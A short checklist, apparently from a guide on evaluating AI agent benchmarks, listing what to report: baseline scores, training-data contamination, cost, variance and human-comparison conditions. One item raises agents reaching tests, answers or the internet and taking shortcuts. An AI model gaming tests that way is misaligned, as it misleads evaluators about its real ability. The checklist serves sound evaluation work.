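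- The scores of an agent that does nothing and of a known correct solution. The do-nothing agent should score close to zero and the correct solution close to 100%.
- Whether the tasks or their solutions were public before the model's training ended.
- Whether the agent could reach the tests, the answers or the internet, and whether anyone read its successful trajectories to look for shortcuts.
- The number of tasks and runs, with a margin of error, and how often the agent passes the same task every time.
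- The cost per task, and how a simpler method performs at the same cost.
- What tools, time and feedback the people in any human comparison had, and whether their failed attempts counted.
- What share of the passing work its intended users would accept, and how long they would need to fix the rest.
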